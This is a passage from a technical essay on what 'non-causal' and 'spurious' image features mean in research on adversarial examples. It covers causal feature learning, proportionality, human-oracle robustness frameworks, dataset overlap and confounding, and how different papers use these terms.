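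We can call the texture a *screened-off feature*, because it predicts the label but adds nothing for someone who knows the features people use. No category in Chalupka and colleagues' scheme fits it well. It is not the visual cause, because the label's probability depends only on the shape. It is not a "spurious correlate" either, because it doesn't separate any observational groups. They treat whatever the image contains beyond $C$ and $S$ as noise irrelevant to the behaviour, but the texture predicts the label 93.2% of the time.

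| Feature | Predicts the label by itself? | Adds anything once we know the features people use? | Does changing it alone change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Yes | It is one of them | Yes |
| White background in the laptop example | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine texture | Yes | No | No |

The white background behaves like the vertical bar, because it carries information about the search word. The texture carries information only about the animal, and in this example the annotators learn about the animal only from its shape.

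### What "non-causal" means on this account

On this account, a feature causes the label if annotators give the label with different probabilities to some pair of images that differ in that feature but match in the other relevant features. Such a feature is *label-changing*. A predictive feature with no such pair is non-causal.

A feature is a cause of the label if changing that feature alone changes the label of even one image. Suppose an annotator writes "cat" whenever she sees pointed ears or whiskers. If someone erases the whiskers from a clear photograph, she still writes "cat" because of the ears. If a hat hides the ears, erasing the whiskers changes her answer. Whiskers are therefore a cause of the label, even though most photographs would keep their label without them. So if an experimenter changes a feature in a few clear photographs and sees no effect, people may still use that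 feature.

The same annotator shows why screening off cannot replace the test of changing a feature. The visual cause of her label is "ears or whiskers". Once we know that a picture has at least one of the two, learning that it has whiskers tells us nothing more about her label, even though she uses whiskers to decide. This is because the visual cause is so compressed that it amounts to her label, which makes the evidence she used redundant. To decide whether a feature is screened off in the sense that matters, we need to know which separate features she uses, and we learn that by changing features and seeing whether her answers change.

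On this reading, "non-causal" means "not used in choosing this label", which is more specific than "not used by human perception". An annotator may see that a cat is sitting on a red cushion, but she would still choose the label "cat" if the cushion were blue. The cushion's colour is therefore non-causal for "cat", even though she sees it. It would become a cause if the task were to name the colour of the furniture. Similarly, a coat pattern that doesn't affect the choice between "cat" and "dog" may decide between "tabby" and "Siamese".

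Different label names can also describe the same effect. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends the causal partition to effects, putting two responses in the same group if each image makes them equally likely. If workers chose ImageNet's "sunglass" and "sunglasses" equally often for every possible picture, the two names would count as one effect, and no feature could cause one rather than the other.

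### Features that share pixels

The definition of a label-changing feature requires changing one feature while holding others fixed. Chalupka and colleagues point out that two features may involve the same pixels. For example, $C$ could be an image's average brightness and $S$ the presence of certain shapes. Brightening the image while holding $S$ fixed then requires changing the pixels that make up the shapes without removing the shapes.

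Sometimes no image has the required combination of features. Chalupka and colleagues don't consider this a special problem, because they expect physical constraints to limit interventions on ordinary variables much more than they limit changes to an image. That seems right, but some questions about features still have no answer. Nobody can remove every fine line from a picture of a cat and keep its whiskers, so it makes no sense to ask how an annotator would label a picture with whiskers and no fine lines.

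It is also unclear which other features an experimenter should hold fixed. The texture example describes each picture by its shape and texture. We could instead describe it by its texture and its *match*, meaning whether the texture fits the shape. This description contains the same information, because texture and match together determine the shape. Now take a cat picture with cat texture, and change the texture to a dog's while holding the match fixed. The picture must then have a dog's shape too, so the annotator writes "dog". Under this description, changing the texture "alone" does change the label.

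The causal partition gives a reason to prefer the first description. It divides the images by shape, whatever we call their features. Shape alone determines the probability of each label, while texture and match do so only together. So an experimenter testing texture should hold shape fixed, and texture then has no effect.

This settles how to describe the labelling function, but not how perception works. An annotator could judge the texture and whether it matches the shape, then work out her answer from both. She could give the same labels as an annotator who looks only at the shape. Her perception uses the texture, but no experiment that recorded only labels could reveal it. The claim that human *perception* does not use a feature is therefore stronger than the claim that the feature does not change labels, and it needs other evidence, such as response times or brain activity.

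### More than one way to set a feature

Instructions such as "raise the texture to a medium level" can also be ambiguous. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with a hypothetical example in which one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it. Researchers don't know this, so they measure only total cholesterol. A person's total can be medium because LDL is high and HDL is low, which gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease, or because LDL is low and HDL is high, which gives a probability of 0.1. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" therefore has no single effect on heart disease.

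Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation and warn that a randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity. The trial would produce one number, which would depend on how the particular diet or drug changed the two kinds of cholesterol. It would be better to report the full range of possible effects or to answer "can't tell".

An ambiguous manipulation can still have a definite, or *determinate*, effect. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of reaching a medium total, so the effect of a medium total on heart disease is determinate, although its effects on other diseases may not be.

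"Fine detail" in a photograph could, like total cholesterol, combine parts that have different effects. Suppose it consists of whiskers, which people use to recognise cats, and film grain, which they ignore. One experimenter erases whiskers and finds that some labels change. Another removes the same amount of grain and finds that none do. If both call this "reducing fine detail", their results will seem to conflict because the phrase covers two different changes.

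The same problem affects the mixed features that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, which are sums of a predictive feature and a useless pattern. If people use the predictive part, whether the sum causes the label depends on how an experimenter raises it. Changing the predictive part may change the label, but changing the useless part won't.

The causal partition avoids this ambiguity because all the images in a group have the same effect. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* (Fang and Zhang, 2024) restates the idea of Chalupka and colleagues as the claim that the best variable to name as the cause is the coarsest grouping of images in which every group has a determinate effect. In the texture example, shape meets this condition. Texture does not, because annotators call an image with cat texture "cat" with probability 0.98 if it has a cat's shape and 0.02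 if it has a dog's.

### How finely to describe a cause

A preference for the coarsest grouping needs some defence, because more detailed descriptions of a cause can also be true. Woodward (2021), in *Proportionality*, discusses this problem using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo holds that the target's being red caused the peck and that its being scarlet did not, because she would have pecked at any shade of red. He thinks a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include everything needed for the effect and nothing more.

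The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object to making this a condition of truth. Suppose a quantity $Y$ equals 6 whenever $X$ is 3 or 22. If $X$ was in fact 3, it seems wrong to deny that $X=3$ caused $Y=6$ merely because $X=22$ would have had the same effect.

Woodward agrees with them and distinguishes two faults in causal claims. A claim is false if it reports a dependence that does not exist, for example that Sophie pecks at any coloured target. It suffers from *omission* if it leaves out a dependence that exists. "Scarlet made her peck" omits that crimson would have done so too. Omission comes in degrees, so Woodward treats proportionality as something that makes causal claims better, not as a test of whether they are true.

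In the texture example, 95% of pictures have either a cat's shape with cat texture or a dog's shape with dog texture. Changing the first combination to the second reliably changes the label, so someone might say the *combination* of cat shape and cat texture caused the annotator to write "cat". Yablo would call this false. On Woodward's view it is true but omits that the cat shape would have been enough with any texture.

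Woodward's view seems better here, and it suggests a different account of some adversarial examples. A network that responds to the combination of shape and texture has learned a real cause of the label, but in too narrow a form. When an attacker changes the texture, the combination disappears and the network changes its answer, while people give the same label because the shape is still there. The texture by itself is still non-causal, but the network's internal feature is not simply causal or non-causal.

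Fang and Zhang give another reason to prefer the broader description, which is that it is more informative. The claim that red rather than non-red makes Sophie peck implies that she will peck at scarlet and not at cyan, but the reverse implication does not hold. They offer this as a reply to the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall, who argued that an earlier version of Woodward's account gave no reason to prefer "red or not red" to "scarlet or cyan".

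Franklin-Hall also asked why, if Sophie pecks whenever someone tickles her, we shouldn't cite the still broader variable "red food or tickling" as the cause. Fang and Zhang reply that proportionality depends on which possibilities an investigator chooses to consider. Likewise, if an investigator considers only pictures in which shape and texture match, nothing favours shape over texture as the cause of the label. Only mismatched pictures distinguish them, and a dataset may contain few or none.

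With real annotators, the causal partition can also be too fine, because it puts two images in the same group only if their effects are exactly equal. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, point out that if every state has its own distinctive effect, no two states belong together and the partition is useless. Suppose that changing the texture lowered the probability of "cat" from 0.980 to 0.979. The texture would then strictly count as label-changing, although this effect is tiny compared with its predictive strength. In practice, "non-causal" has to mean "with an effect smaller than some stated amount".

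Philosophical work on proportionality offers little help in choosing that amount. In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, a comment on Woodward's book, Kinney and Lombrozo observe that his criterion works against lossy compression, which simplifies a description by giving up a little information about the effect. They add that Woodward says much less about causes that only change probabilities, and the causes of annotators' labels are of that kind.

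Huang and colleagues prove that approximate groupings always exist if the condition is loose enough. They require the average effect within any sufficiently large part of a group to be close to the average for the whole group, so small parts can behave differently. This condition may be good enough for the survey and employment data they study, but it gives little protection against an attacker, who looks for the rare images whose effects differ from the average.

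### The human oracle

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2016) reached similar conclusions without causal diagrams. It compares a trained classifier, $f_1$, with an *oracle*, $f_2$, whatever process produces the correct labels. For photographs, the oracle is usually a group of human annotators. When the task is to detect malicious PDF files, it can be a virtual machine that runs each file to see what it does.

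Wang and colleagues split both the classifier and the oracle into two steps. A function $g$ extracts features from the image, and a simple rule $c$ turns them into a label, so that $f_1=c_1\circ g_1$ and $f_2=c_2\circ g_2$. Given an image $x$, an adversarial example is an image $x'$ for which

$$f_1(x')\ne f_1(x),\qquad f_2(x')=f_2(x),\qquad d_2\big(g_2(x),g_2(x')\big)<\delta_2 .$$

Here $d_2$ measures the distance between two images in the features that the *oracle* uses, and $\delta_2$ is a small number. This condition replaces the usual limit on pixel changes. Wang and colleagues remark that people can ignore the background when they decide whether a picture shows a handwritten "0". On their definition, repainting the whole background could therefore count as a very small change.

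Wang and colleagues call a feature *unnecessary* if the classifier extracts it but the oracle doesn't use it. Their example is a classifier that uses two correlated features, only one of which the oracle needs. The other corresponds closely to the texture $F$. An attacker can change it a lot without changing any feature the oracle uses. They conclude that even one unnecessary feature prevents a classifier from being fully robust, however accurate it is. They also suggest that different networks tend to pick up similar unnecessary features, which would explain why the same altered image often fools several of them.

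A classifier that makes the opposite mistake, lacking some of the oracle's features but having no unnecessary ones, is robust but inaccurate. As an extreme case, Wang and colleagues mention a classifier that is impossible to fool but useless because it gives the same answer to every image.

Their conclusion about unnecessary features is too strong as stated. They hold that, for classifiers whose outputs don't jump abruptly, robustness depends on the features a classifier extracts and not on the rule that turns those features into a label. But suppose a network extracts both shape and texture, and its final rule gives texture no weight. Changing the texture then cannot change the network's output. A network becomes vulnerable when it *relies* on a feature that the oracle ignores, as the network with 90% accurate shape readings does.

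The framework also starts from the features people use, whereas Chalupka and colleagues derive the visual cause from people's responses to altered images. Wang and colleagues defend their two-step model of the oracle with brain research that describes object recognition as a series of stages ending in the inferior temporal cortex, and they say the model captures this process exactly. But evidence that the brain extracts features in stages doesn't show which features it extracts, so it can't establish that a particular texture is unnecessary.

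Finally, their oracle makes no random errors, and they leave noisy oracles to future work. The annotators in the texture example misread 2% of shapes. If those errors are random, an annotator will sometimes label the same picture differently the second time. The condition $f_2(x')=f_2(x)$ then has to be replaced by a comparison of label probabilities, which is how Chalupka and colleagues define the causal partition.

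## Can labelled photographs reveal which features annotators used?

Labels may not reveal whether annotators used shape or fine texture, because a collection contains their answers only for the images they saw. This can be true even if the annotators saw only the pictures, chose freely among the class names and made no slips, so that every label is a true response to its image.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

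In the texture example, texture matched shape in 95% of the pictures, and the other 5% showed that the labels followed the shape. If texture matched shape in every picture, the rules "write 'cat' if the shape is a cat's" and "write 'cat' if the texture is a cat's" would both give the same label to each picture. They would give different labels to a picture with a cat's shape and a dog's texture, but nobody would have labelled such a picture.

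More generally, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two candidates for the human labelling function, and let $P(x)$ be the probability that the collection process produces image $x$. If

$$h_1(x)=h_2(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } P(x)>0,$$

both candidates predict exactly the same images with the same labels. No amount of data from this process can favour one over the other. Which rule a network learns will depend on its design and its training method.

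To separate the effects of two features, we need pictures in which they are mismatched. Without such pictures, the data lack *overlap*. Rare mismatches are nearly as unhelpful as none. If one picture in 100,000 has mismatched shape and texture, the probability that a collection of 50,000 contains no such picture is about 0.61.

Adversarial examples are often among the images that the dataset lacks. A camera is very unlikely to produce a picture of a cat with exactly the faint pattern that an attacker has computed, so the dataset has no human label for that image. A network that relies on texture can therefore classify every labelled picture correctly and still misclassify the attacker's image.

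### Missing pictures and misleading labels

Confounding is a different problem from missing combinations of features. In the laptop example, the dataset has plenty of white and non-white backgrounds under both names, but the search word makes the background a misleading clue. Adding a million pictures from the same searches would only make the estimate of the misleading correlation more precise. When texture always matches shape, the labels are not misleading, but the dataset lacks pictures in which the two differ.

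The two problems need different remedies. Showing ImageNet's pictures to new annotators who choose freely among all the names would remove the search word's influence, but it would not add any cats with dog texture. Searching for oddly textured animals and asking workers the old yes-or-no question would add unusual pictures but keep the search word's influence. Altering pictures and letting new people name them freely deals with both problems.

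### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Running a separate experiment on every image is infeasible. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible black-and-white images even at ten by ten pixels. Chalupka and colleagues proposed the Causal Coarsening Theorem as a way to run far fewer experiments. Under the theorem, the causal partition is almost always a *coarsening* of the observational partition, so we can obtain it by merging whole observational groups. When this holds, images that predict a behaviour equally well also have the same effect on it, and an experimenter needs to test only one image from each group.

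Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, gives probabilities for the images with horizontal and vertical bars. For someone who merely finds an image, the probability that the behaviour does not occur is 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, depending on which of the four groups the image belongs to. If someone instead inserted one image from each group, that probability would be 0.17 for the first two groups and 0.83 for the other two. Four experiments would therefore show that the four groups merge into two. Chalupka and colleagues note in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* that such experiments are necessary because observational data alone cannot in general determine the causal partition.

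"Almost always" has an exact meaning here. The exceptions have Lebesgue measure zero, so they take up no volume in the space of possible probability distributions, just as a line takes up no area on a page. Exceptions do exist, and a made-up one shows why they are rare. Let a hidden condition hold half the time. When it holds, image $a$ appears three times as often as image $b$, and when it doesn't, $b$ appears three times as often as $a$. Let the behaviour have these probabilities:

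| Image | Condition absent | Condition present | For someone who finds the image | After someone inserts the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $b$ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An observer would put $a$ and $b$ in the same group, although they have different effects. But this depends on a coincidence. If the condition holds with probability $g$ and everything else stays the same, the two observed probabilities are equal only if

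$$\left(g-\tfrac12\right)^2=0 .$$

Any other value of $g$ breaks the tie. The proof of the theorem generalises this step. For any two images with different effects, the requirement that their observed probabilities match can be written as a polynomial equation, and that equation fails in at least one case. By a standard lemma, a polynomial equation that fails somewhere can hold only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have measure zero.

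The original theorem applied this idea to the wrong set of distributions. It claimed that almost all distributions with a given observational partition have a coarser causal partition. But if we consider only distributions in which $a$ and $b$ have the same observed probability, we have built the coincidence in, and their effects will usually differ. A corrected version appeared in 2017. As Huang and colleagues restate it, the theorem fixes the causal partition and a *confounding partition*, which groups images that are equally likely under every hidden condition. (Their informal summary reverses which partition is coarser, but their formal statement is right.) Eberhardt mentions this condition only as a "technical assumption about the nature of confounding", but the savings depend on it. Observational groups are large only if many images have both the same effect and the same relation to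 the hidden conditions. The bar images do, because the position of a bar makes no difference to either.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties may be common. In the example above, the observed probabilities of $a$ and $b$ differ by less than 0.01 whenever $g$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, although their effects always differ by 0.2. With limited data, a researcher would probably merge the two images by mistake. Most photographs in a dataset also appear only once, with one label, so a model has to estimate even their observational groups by comparing similar pictures.

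If annotators see only the image and know nothing else about its origin, the two partitions already coincide on the labelled images, so the theorem has nothing left to merge. It also doesn't show how to extend the groups to images that nobody labelled. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka and colleagues do this by training a classifier on the images they have. They acknowledge that their method works perfectly only if the probability of each response varies smoothly from image to image. Their simulated experiment also used equal numbers of images with only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, both, and neither. They explain that they could design such an ideal dataset only because they already knew which features were causal.

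### Asking about altered images

A more direct way to extend the groups is to produce new images and find out how people respond to them. Chalupka and colleagues do this with a *manipulator*, a function that changes an image's effect by altering the image as little as possible. For an image $i$ and a desired causal group $k$, it returns

$$M_C(i,k)=\arg\min_{\hat\imath\,:\,C(\hat\imath)=k} d(i,\hat\imath),$$

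the image closest to $i$ among all the images in group $k$. The distance $d$ in their experiments is the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The true visual cause $C$ is unknown, so a neural network has to stand in for it. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train the network on images whose effects are known.
2. Alter a random selection of images, looking for small changes that move them into a different group according to the network.
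3. Find out the true response to each altered image.
4. Add the altered images to the training data with these responses.

The *manipulation error* is the share of altered images that do not have the intended effect. These failures are closely related to adversarial examples, because the alteration changes the network's answer but not that of the person or system it imitates.

In the experiment with bar images, a computer simulated the behaviour, so the true responses were available at no cost. The manipulator at first failed almost 40% of the time. After twenty rounds it failed about 6% of the time, and it had learned to add and remove horizontal bars while leaving vertical bars alone. (One caption says that the training lasted ten rounds.)

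Confounding did not cause the early failures, because the researchers had already used the theorem to give every training image its correct causal label. The network's mistakes were on images it had not seen. For example, a bar in this experiment is a complete row of black pixels. The training images contained full bars and scattered noise, so the network had little from which to learn that a row with one missing pixel is not a bar.

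In the second experiment, Chalupka and colleagues asked people to label altered MNIST digits. They trained ten networks, each to detect one digit. Each network started with 5,000 training images, half of them showing its digit. It then altered 1,000 of these, turning its own digit into something else and other digits into its own. The researchers mixed all 10,000 altered images and showed each one to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who typed the digit they saw, or a question mark if they recognised none. The majority answer became the label, and the researchers retrained the networks on the enlarged datasets. Each round needed 200 workers, who judged 250 images each.

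The manipulation error fell from round to round, as it had with the bars. But the alterations also grew larger, whereas their size had stayed nearly constant for the bar images. Chalupka and colleagues explain that a successful alteration has to change substantial parts of a digit, such as whole strokes. So the networks initially placed the boundary between digits too close to the original images, and the workers' answers moved it further away.

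Chalupka and colleagues suggest that their procedure could be seen as an attempt to train a classifier that resists adversarial examples. They measured how often alterations convinced people, but did not measure how well the final networks withstood a new attack. The procedure also doesn't show which single feature changed a worker's answer, because the manipulator looks for the nearest suitable image without checking that the image's other features have stayed the same.

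### Are standard datasets "already causal data"?

Chalupka and colleagues remark that every standard vision dataset is "already causal data". That description fits the workers' answers to the researchers' altered digits, since the workers responded only to the images.

ImageNet's workers, by contrast, judged each picture together with a proposed name. If they knew nothing else about where the picture came from, their answers are causal data about pairs of pictures and names. The recorded label is not such data, because it also depends on the search word.

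If we treat the photograph and question together as the stimulus, the confounding disappears, but an overlap problem remains. Workers judged whether a photograph from the "notebook" search showed a notebook, but they may never have judged whether it showed a laptop. The dataset also leaves out rejected pictures, so it contains few of the "no" answers that would show where a name stops applying. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues filled in some of the missing pairs by asking workers about other plausible names.

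Even if annotators name every picture freely, their labels are causal data only about the pictures in the collection. In Chalupka and colleagues' experiment, for example, networks trained on MNIST's labels, which are almost always right, still needed people's answers about altered digits.

### When ordinary training should be enough

Ahuja and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about human-labelled images. They consider *covariate shift*, in which the mix of images differs between data sources but the relation between image and label stays the same. This reasonably describes labels from people who see only the pictures. In an invented dialogue in their supplement, a student adds the condition that the groups of people labelling each source must not differ much.

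Under covariate shift, Ahuja and colleagues prove that ordinary training and invariant risk minimization lead to the same rule if there is enough data. They also compare how many images the two methods need. With a finite set of candidate rules $\mathcal H$, ordinary training comes within $\nu$ of the lowest achievable average penalty, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of images is greater than

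$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta},$$

where $L$ is an upper limit on the penalty for one image. For a large set of rules, the corresponding number for invariant risk minimization has a 4 in place of the 2, which makes little difference.

They tested this on their version of Colored MNIST, in which colour predicted the label only because of how they selected the images. As in the original dataset, colour usually matched the label in the training images and rarely did in the test images, and the match rates were the same. With 1,000 training images, ordinary training got 47% of the test images wrong, compared with 43% for invariant risk minimization. With 60,000, the error rates were 8% and 10%. Colour was a strong predictor at both sizes, but the larger training set had enough images with the "wrong" colour for both methods to learn the digits. On the original Colored MNIST,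 where the label determined the colour, ordinary training still got 72% of the test images wrong with 60,000 training images, compared with 33% for invariant risk minimization.

The proof assumes that every source can produce every possible image. This removes the overlap problem, because cats with dog texture would eventually turn up in each source. Real collections of photographs don't meet this condition. Invariance methods can't help either if texture matches shape perfectly in every source, because the shape rule and the texture rule would both be perfectly stable.

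Ahuja and colleagues also assume that the correct rule is among those the network can learn. The network that reads shapes correctly only 90% of the time doesn't meet this assumption. If it reads "cat" from a picture with dog texture, the probability that the shape is a cat's is 0.32 when texture matches shape in 95% of pictures. In a source where they match in only 80%, the probability is 0.69, so the best guess changes from "dog" to "cat". The annotators use the same rule in both sources, but the best rule for this network differs. An invariance method might then help by discouraging the use of texture, even though people labelled every picture.

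### Labels copied onto altered images

Researchers often add images to a training set without asking anyone to label them. They mirror, crop or recolour a photograph and give the result the original label. In adversarial training, they alter each image to fool the network and keep its label as well. If an annotator gave image $x$ the label $y$, adding an altered image $x'$ with the same label amounts to assuming that people would respond to both in the same way:

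$$P(Y\mid man(x'))=P(Y\mid man(x)).$$

A researcher who gives an altered image the original's label puts the two images in the same causal group without an experiment. This is safe for a mirrored photograph of a cat, but rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn produces a 9, and cropping a photograph labelled "laptop" may leave only the desk. In adversarial training, researchers assume that no change within the perturbation budget alters people's answers. Even that assumption can fail for an ambiguous digit, because a small change may switch most people's reading from 3 to 5.

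When the assumption is right, copied labels can replace an experiment. In the laptop example, suppose researchers repaint the backgrounds at random and keep all the labels. The share of white-background pictures labelled "notebook" falls from 80% to 50%, so the background no longer helps a network predict the label. However, copying can't correct the names, because each altered picture keeps the name the original search gave it.

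Copied labels also can't show which features people used. If researchers add pictures of cats with dog texture and label them all "cat", the network will learn to prefer shape because the researchers chose the answer. If people used texture, this training would move the network away from the human labelling function. Researchers could test the copied labels by showing people some of the altered pictures. If 300 randomly chosen pictures all kept their labels, the researchers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pictures would lose theirs. That estimate would apply only to similar pictures altered in the same way.

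## What do researchers mean when they call an image feature non-causal?

Papers on image classifiers use "non-causal" in different ways. The term can mean that a feature has no effect on the annotated label, on whether the object is in the scene, or on the network's prediction. Some papers switch between these meanings without explanation, and others use "spurious" for features that nobody has tested for any effect.

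### Causes of the label, the object and the network's answer

In the theory of Chalupka and colleagues, which is about the labels people give images, a feature is causal if changing it alone changes those labels.

*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2016) instead defines causal features in terms of the scene, as "those that cause the presence of the object in the scene". Anticausal features are those that the object's presence causes. The paper distinguishes the two by imagining that something is removed from the scene. If a bridge were removed, the car crossing it could not be there either, but removing the car would leave the bridge in place. Across a collection of images, bridges cause the presence of cars if removing the bridge would remove the car in sufficiently more images than removing the car would remove the bridge.

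Lopez-Paz and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the scene that a network detects. This is sensible because the pixels in an image can't cause a car to be on a bridge. They give asphalt as a cause of a car's presence, and the car's wheels and shadow as effects of it. They expected features inside the box drawn around an object to be mostly anticausal, since many of them are parts of the object, and they report a consistent relationship of this kind. They distinguish their question from that of Chalupka and colleagues, who study which pixel changes lead to different labels.

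In *CausAdv*, Debbi (2024) looks for causes of the network's answer. The network's filters are small pattern detectors whose outputs feed into the final decision. Debbi removes the filters in the last such layer one at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls, from $P$ to $P'$. The difference $P-P'$ is the filter's "counterfactual information", or CI, and a filter is "causal if its CI > 0". All other filters are non-causal, including any whose removal *raises* the probability. "Non-causal" is a misleading name for filters of that kind, because they influence the answer by supporting a rival class.

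Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, also take the network's output as the effect, but they treat individual pixels as the possible causes. A set of pixel values is an *actual cause* of the output if changing those values would change the output, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and if no smaller set would do. In their example, two people, A and C, vote for a candidate who needs only one vote to win. Neither vote alone is an actual cause of her winning, because the other would have been enough, but the two votes together are. A's vote is still an *explanation* of the win, since it guarantees the result whatever the others do. Similarly, a network's output "cat" may have several explanations, such as the ears and nose, or the tail and hind paws.

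These terms apply to an annotator who writes "cat" whenever she sees pointed ears or whiskers. If a photograph shows both, the actual cause of her label is the ears and whiskers together, but either one alone explains it.

The three meanings can differ widely. In an invented example, a network recognises cars by the road surface and a fine texture in the paintwork, and does not respond to wheels. Annotators label cars by their shape, including the wheels.

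| Feature | Does changing it change the annotators' labels? | Does it cause the car to be there? | Does changing it change the network's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Yes | No, they come with the car | No |
| Road surface | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine texture of the paint | No | No | Yes |

Every feature in the table is causal in one column and non-causal in another. The last column shows that "non-causal" in the claim "attackers exploit non-causal features" cannot mean that the features have no effect on the network's answer. If an attacker fools a network by altering a texture, the texture must have been a cause of the network's answer.

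Debbi's paper contains both meanings of "non-causal". It describes earlier research as showing that perturbations exploit "non-causal dependencies between features and labels". The paper calls features robust if they pass its own test, but that test measures effects on the network, so a filter that detects the paint texture would pass easily.

### Parts of the object

*Causal ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) uses "causal" in yet another sense. It defines causal features as those that "are always a part of the object", and spurious features as those that tend to appear with the object without being part of it. Fingers, for example, are spurious for the class "band aid". The paper also describes spurious features as "causally unrelated to the true label", as if the two descriptions were equivalent.

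In one study, researchers took an adversarially trained network and, for each of 232 ImageNet classes, picked the five internal features that contributed most to the network's choice of that class. Five workers judged each feature. They saw the five images that activated it most strongly, with the important regions highlighted, next to a definition of the class and example photographs. They said whether the highlighted thing belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority chose a separate object or the background for 160 of the 1,160 features, and 93 of the classes had at least one such feature. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000, including all five features for 15 of the classes.

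These judgments show what people regard as part of an object, which can differ from what affects their labels. An annotator might be more willing to write "band aid" for a small beige strip on a finger than for the same strip on a table. The finger would then affect the label even though it is not part of the band aid. Conversely, a petrol cap is part of a car, but few people would need to see it before writing "car".

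Singla and Feizi did run interventions on networks, adding noise to the highlighted image regions. For the class "drake", corrupting any of the spurious features lowered a standard network's accuracy by more than 40%, while corrupting any of the causal ones lowered it by less than 5%. Across four standard networks, they found no significant difference in effect between the two kinds of region. The "spurious" features therefore helped cause the networks' answers, often as strongly as the "causal" ones did.

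Singla and Feizi later renamed the dataset Salient ImageNet, and the 2022 follow-up uses "core" where they had used "causal". "Core" better describes what the workers were judging, but the new term alone isn't evidence that anyone had come to doubt the causal claim.

Singla and Feizi's spurious features also seem to overlap little with the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues defined. The candidate features came from a network trained to resist small changes, so they were unlikely to include patterns that an attacker can easily flip. The annotators rejected things anyone can see, such as flowers and fingers. A fine texture in a cat's fur would be causal by Singla and Feizi's definition, even if every annotator ignored it, because it is part of the cat.

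### Why researchers object to a correlation

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that arises from chance or a common cause, without either variable affecting the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined whether machine-learning researchers use "spurious" in this sense. They searched an index of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and got 713 results. They developed categories using 65 papers, including some they found through bibliographies, then applied them to the rest. A paper could fall into several categories. After they removed irrelevant and poor-quality papers, 287 remained.

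| Standard the correlation fails | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It should hold on new data (generalizability) | 126 | 44% |
| It should be relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It should not be socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person doing the task should use it (human-likeness) | 53 | 18% |
| It should be causal | 12 | 4% |

The last category in the published table is spelled "Casual", evidently a typo for "causal". Bell and Wang say that very few papers in their first batch relied on causal theory or a formal causal definition.

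One of their examples fails all of the first four standards. A network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because its position differed between hospitals. The token has no bearing on the disease, it would mislead the network at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone.

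Other correlations are spurious in the statistician's sense but still stable. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Moonlight does not move the sea, so the correlation between brightness and tides is spurious, yet it holds from year to year. A screened-off texture's correlation with the label could be just as stable, at least until an attacker changes the texture.

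Only 18% of the papers in Bell and Wang's sample appealed to what a person would use, so "not used by human perception" would be a poor guess at what a researcher means by "spurious". It may be a better guess for papers on adversarial examples. Bell and Wang did not search for "adversarial" or "non-causal", and their sample includes work on language as well as images.

Researchers also criticize human-likeness as a standard. Psychologists have mostly studied people from Western, educated and rich societies, and some findings about visual perception seem to differ substantially elsewhere. Researchers also disagree about what human-likeness requires. Some want a network to give the same answers as people, while others want it to reach those answers in the same way, which would require a much better account of human vision than anyone has.

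Whether a feature is relevant also depends on human choices, such as which classes to include. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph, labeled "tench", of an angler holding a fish. ImageNet has a class for scuba divers but none for anglers or people in general, so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant. With a different list of classes, the label could depend on the angler's face.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder". This seems true of which question researchers choose to ask, but not of the answer. Once researchers specify that they mean an effect on the labels given by a particular group of annotators, an experiment can show whether a feature has that effect, whatever the researchers expected or wanted.

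### What CausalAdv infers from human decisions

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang and colleagues observe that perturbations don't change people's decisions, and infer that they alter only nuisance factors. This assumes that changing any task-relevant factor would change the decisions of both people and networks. That assumption is too strong. The annotator who looks for ears or whiskers does use whiskers, but erasing them often doesn't change her answer.

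In the paper's causal diagram, a content variable $C$ and a style variable $S$ together produce the image $X$. Content alone determines the label $Y$, and style is independent of content. The diagram has no arrow from the image to the label, so it does not describe annotators who label a picture by looking at it. Zhang and colleagues point out that style and label become correlated once the image is known, and they blame adversarial vulnerability on this correlation.

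A small example shows what kind of correlation it is. An animal's coat is dark (0) or pale (1) and the light is dim (0) or bright (1), each with equal chance and independently. The brightness of the picture is the sum of the two, and the label records the coat. For a picture with brightness 1, learning that the light was dim settles the matter, since the coat must be pale. But the light alone says nothing about the coat:

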